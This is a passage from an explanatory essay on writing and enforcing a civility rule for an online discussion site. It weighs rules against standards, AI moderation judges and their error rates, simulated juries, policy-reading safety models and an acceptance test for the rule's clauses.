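| 0.6 to 0.9 (clauses C and D) | The comment stays up until a person decides | A panel of three people |
| Below 0.6 | Nothing | Not needed |

Comments the judge labels "either" also go to a person. The cut-offs of 0.6 and 0.9 are policy choices, and owners who care more about free discussion could raise them.

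Even if an average of 92% of members would object to comments that contain name-calling, only 70% might object to a particular one, such as "Nice work, genius". The judge should therefore name the surveyed comment most similar to the new one, and the site should send the new comment to a human reviewer if fewer than 90% of members would object to the surveyed one.

Current models' estimates of p for individual comments are probably too rough to use, though relying on them would be simpler. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, had models predict whether particular people would find a text offensive, then averaged the predictions for each text. The best method had a mean squared error of 0.128 with prompting alone and 0.075 after training. Taking square roots gives typical errors in p of about 0.36 and 0.27. A judge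 that is often wrong by 0.27 can't reliably tell 0.6 from 0.9. Some of this error comes from the human data, since one of the three datasets had fewer than nine raters per text, but that could account for at most about 0.03 of the mean squared error. The trained models were small, so larger ones might do better.

A model's confidence is not an estimate of p either, but it may help decide which comments people should check first. Mazzoni and Failla found Jev's confidence useful for this in several settings, though it did not consistently match how often Jev was right. Laya's confidence was less useful.

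High agreement among members also doesn't mean the judge applies a clause correctly. On the random Bluesky posts, Gemini 3.5 had the highest F1 of the models tested, but 45% of its flags were wrong. That figure is imprecise because the sample contained only about 27 unsafe posts, but it is a strong reason not to let software hide comments based only on the judge's flags. Before allowing automatic hiding for clauses A and B, the owners should have people check a few hundred flags. If fewer than nine in ten are right, a person should make those decisions too.

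### What a list of acts leaves out

A member who has read the new rule could write, "I'm sure you'll understand the report one day, Neil. Most people manage it." Most members would probably call this uncivil, but it breaks none of the four clauses, even if someone posts ten such replies in a row. Critics can fairly say that the owners have banned only the kinds of incivility that are easy to agree about, which may not be the most harmful kinds, and have shown spiteful members how to stay within the rules.

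Lawyers would describe this as a choice between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule, while a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow explains that lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, while a judge settles much of the content of a standard afterwards. Rules therefore take more work to write, while standards take more work to apply and make it harder for people to know what they may do. Rules tend to be worth the extra work when the same kind of case comes up often.

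Suppose a clause costs $3,000 to write and test, and saves a moderator 20 seconds on each disputed comment. At $15 an hour, that is about 8 cents a comment, so the clause pays for itself after 36,000 disputed comments. An AI judge weakens this savings argument for detailed clauses because it can apply "be civil" for much less than 8 cents a comment. But lower costs don't help members predict the judge's decisions, and predictability is the stronger reason for rules when a site removes people's comments.

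He, Nadeem and colleagues add that vague wording can help people agree on a text, because each expects their own reading to prevail. They also argue that the value of broad standards depends on institutions, such as courts of appeal, that guard against misreading.

The owners can meet part of the critics' objection with a fifth clause:

> E. Do not show contempt for the person in other ways. Only people apply this clause. The first breach brings an explanation and no penalty.

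Moderators publish each decision under clause E as a new case, which gives members fair warning about similar remarks. This resembles Hart's suggestion that lawmakers withhold penalties until someone has specified what a vague term requires. Members will keep inventing new ways to sneer, so the published cases will always be slightly out of date. A courteous proposal to take the vote away from people of Neil's faith would still be allowed, because it may show no contempt for anyone in the discussion. If the owners want to ban it, they should write a separate rule against attacks on people's rights instead of stretching clause E to cover it.

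### How OpenAI and Anthropic divide rules from judgment

AI developers face the same choice when they write instructions for their own models. OpenAI's Model Spec has a small set of hard rules that nobody can override, mostly to prevent serious harm, and a larger set of defaults that users or developers can change. Civility is mostly a default, so if a user asks the model to roast them, it should generally do so despite a lower-ranking rule against abuse. For grey areas, the Model Spec lists considerations to weigh against each other.

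OpenAI argues that better models still need written rules, because intelligence doesn't settle disputes about values and people would have nothing specific to debate if the only instruction were to be helpful and safe. But it also concedes that explicit rules will never capture everything that matters about a model's behaviour. Guo and Wolfe (2026) published a set of tests based on OpenAI's Model Spec to check whether models interpret it as intended.

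Anthropic relies more on judgment. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, it says it generally prefers to cultivate good values and explain its reasons, because rigid rules can produce bad results in unforeseen situations. It keeps a short list of absolute limits for cases where mistakes would be extremely harmful. Liao and colleagues chose to test the Model Spec because it has an explicit hierarchy and clearer headings for its rules than Claude's constitution. Outsiders may therefore find it harder to check whether a model follows Anthropic's document.

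Both companies combine a few fixed limits with a good deal of judgment, and they differ mainly in emphasis. Their documents govern a chatbot's own conduct. A site that removes people's comments has more reason to rely on rules, because its users need advance warning of what will be penalized. It could still borrow OpenAI's idea of a default that people can change, by letting two friends who enjoy trading insults opt out of clause A in comments to each other.

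### Whose standard should the rule follow?

The worked rule applies one standard to the whole site, and members know that the site's owners are responsible for it. This is the simplest arrangement, but the average member may not notice what hurts a minority. Suppose a nickname targets a group that makes up a tenth of the site, and 95% of that group but only half of the other members find it uncivil. Then p is about 0.55, and the nickname stays up.

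In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) used 16,221 Americans' judgments of 102,463 online comments to simulate moderation teams with different members. They measured how much each team's removals reduced the toxicity that various groups perceived. As the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. Even when teams matched the US population, Black users and lesbian, gay and bisexual users got the smallest reductions. When five moderators decided by majority vote, lesbian, gay and bisexual users did as well as others only once they held about 70% of the places.

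The simulation doesn't count what people lose when moderators remove legitimate speech, so a team that deleted every comment would score perfectly. Even so, its results give the owners a good reason to calculate p separately for the groups that an insult targets. They may then decide to ban the nickname despite its low overall p, and they should publish their reason.

A second option is to let each community set its own standard. Suppose 90% of one community and 10% of an equally large one call a swear word uncivil. Two random members of the whole site will disagree half the time, but two members of the same community will disagree only 18% of the time. This works when people join communities whose norms they share. Dividing people by demographic group would help much less. Wang and colleagues found that two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two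 from different groups, and overall agreement was between 63% and 71%.

A community's moderators may also differ from its members. Chen and Lee simulated a team with the gender, age and education of Reddit's moderators, who are mostly men. That team reduced perceived toxicity by 15.0% for men and 12.1% for women. A team that matched the general population reduced it by 14.9% for men and 17.5% for women.

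The remaining option is a simulated jury, as in *Jury Learning*. The site's owners divide 12 seats among groups, for example giving half to women. They can vary the split by subject, so that more women judge comments about women. The software fills the seats at random with matching raters from a labelled dataset and predicts each juror's score. It repeats this with many juries and reports a typical result. It can also find the smallest change in membership that would reverse the verdict, which shows the owners how much the verdict depends on their choice of jury.

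Modelling individual raters predicted their ratings much more accurately than relying on their groups. On a five-point scale, an ordinary model that predicted the same rating for everyone was off by 0.90 points on average. Adding demographic information alone cut the error to 0.81, while also modelling each rater cut it to 0.61. The average error in predicting Black raters' ratings fell the most, from 1.12 to 0.65. So a jury's declared membership matters, but two juries with the same mix of groups could still vote differently.

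The later system in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) matched or beat jury learning and trained about twice as fast. Such juries have limits, since Wang and colleagues found that no single demographic trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people rated the same text. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) reports that combinations of traits may explain more.

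Prompting a language model to answer as a particular kind of person, instead of using the dataset, is risky. In the tests for *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), two of five models gave opinions further from real groups' opinions than a random baseline. In *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling* (2026), such prompts usually improved predictions of a group's ratings but also made models answer "non-offensive" more often, so a jury built this way might leave up too much offensive content.

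Simulated jurors can also go out of date. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes regularly recruiting new people and retiring those who joined too long ago, though so far the method has been tried only on simulated data. Even if the predictions are accurate, simulated jurors don't hear each other's arguments or explain the decision to the person whose comment they remove.

For this site, the owners should set clauses A and B for everyone, because members agree about them and the penalty is automatic. Communities can add their own rules about swearing. A simulated jury is most useful as a warning that a person should review a comment, either because the jury splits on one that the judge would hide or because jurors from a targeted group object to one that the judge would leave up.

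### Models that read the policy when they use it

Older moderation models learn one standard in training, so changing the rule means collecting new labels. A policy-reading model receives the rule along with each comment, so site owners can change the rule by editing its text. OpenAI released two open models of this kind, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends them for subtle subjects, for sites with too few labelled examples to train a good classifier, and for cases where a well-explained answer matters more than a fast one.

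OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which a model received several policies at once and had to give the right answer under all of them. The larger safeguard model did so for 46.3% of texts and the smaller one for 43.6%. GPT-5 Thinking scored 43.2%, and the general models from which OpenAI built the safeguard models scored about 32%. An internal OpenAI model did best, at 52.2%.

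The 46.3% score understates accuracy on individual policies. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies there were, but if there were five and the errors were independent, the score would mean about 86% accuracy on each. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than the safeguard models, which are also too slow and expensive to run on all the content on a large platform. OpenAI itself uses smaller models to choose which content its internal model should assess.

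OpenAI warns that the reasoning these models write can contain invented material, including language that doesn't reflect the policy they were given. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes another model that can reason about a custom policy and name the categories that a text violates. Such explanations can help a reviewer find the relevant clause, but the person who hears an appeal should read the comment and the rule before the explanation.

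Specialised safety models are not necessarily better at following a new policy. In the Bluesky study, the researchers gave the platform's policy to two such models and to the general models they were based on. People judged 2.7% of the random posts unsafe.

| Model | Posts flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 7.5% | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Llama 4, its general counterpart | 6.7% | 0.30 | 0.83 |
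| Shieldstral | 34.2% | 0.07 | 0.96 |
| Mistral, its general counterpart | 9.7% | 0.22 | 0.88 |

Shieldstral's developers trained it to accept different policies, yet it flagged a third of ordinary posts. The site's owners should therefore test models on their own rule and comments, including ordinary ones, before choosing one.

### An acceptance test for the rule

Before enforcing the rule, the owners need to know whether the text works for people who didn't help write it. They give it, with no other guidance, to ten new readers and three models from different developers. For each clause, the readers and models all judge 100 new comments, some random and some chosen because they nearly break the clause. They also see the message each comment answers, because "Shut up, Neil" means something different between friends who are joking.

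The owners set the pass mark in advance. They count a comment as disputed if at least two of the ten readers disagree with the others, and a clause passes if no more than ten of its 100 comments are disputed. The readers then look again at the disputed comments and explain their answers. The owners sort the disagreements by cause, much as in the audit by Tai and Li. The results in this table are invented.

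| Clause | Disputed comments | Main cause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Name-calling | 6 | Slips, and insults quoted without quotation marks | Keep, and add a case |
| B. Threats | 3 | Slips | Keep |
| C. Demands for silence | 21 | Readers differ over remarks such as "Give it a rest, Neil" | Withdraw |
| D. Accusations of lying | 34 | The text doesn't say how good a reason has to be | Rewrite |

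The owners can repair Clause D by forbidding people to call a person a liar but allowing them to call a statement a lie, so that moderators no longer have to judge anyone's reasons. Clause C is harder to fix, because readers who disagreed about "Give it a rest" kept their answers after rereading it. The owners could choose one answer, but only 74% of members objected to demands for silence, and a sharper clause would mostly enforce the drafters' own taste.

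Tai and Li's procedure has two safeguards worth copying. They revise a passage only when the same problem recurs in most of the cases they review, which stops them from rewriting a rule to fit one odd example. They also never use the final test results to guide further changes. The owners should likewise test the new clause D on fresh comments, since a draft repeatedly revised against the same 100 comments will eventually pass by fitting them. Even 100 comments leave some doubt, because with three disputed comments, the true rate of disputes under clause B could be anywhere from about 1% to 8%.

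The owners should use the models' answers to decide whether people or a model should enforce a clause. If readers agree about a clause but the models don't, the clause is sound, and people should apply it until a model can. If the models agree but readers are split, the clause fails, however consistently a machine would enforce it. The owners should also give each model the clauses in reverse order to see whether any verdicts change, and repeat the whole test whenever they switch models.

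Until the new clause D passes, people decide those cases. "Shut up, Neil" now falls under clause E, where a moderator can explain the problem to its author without penalizing a first breach.
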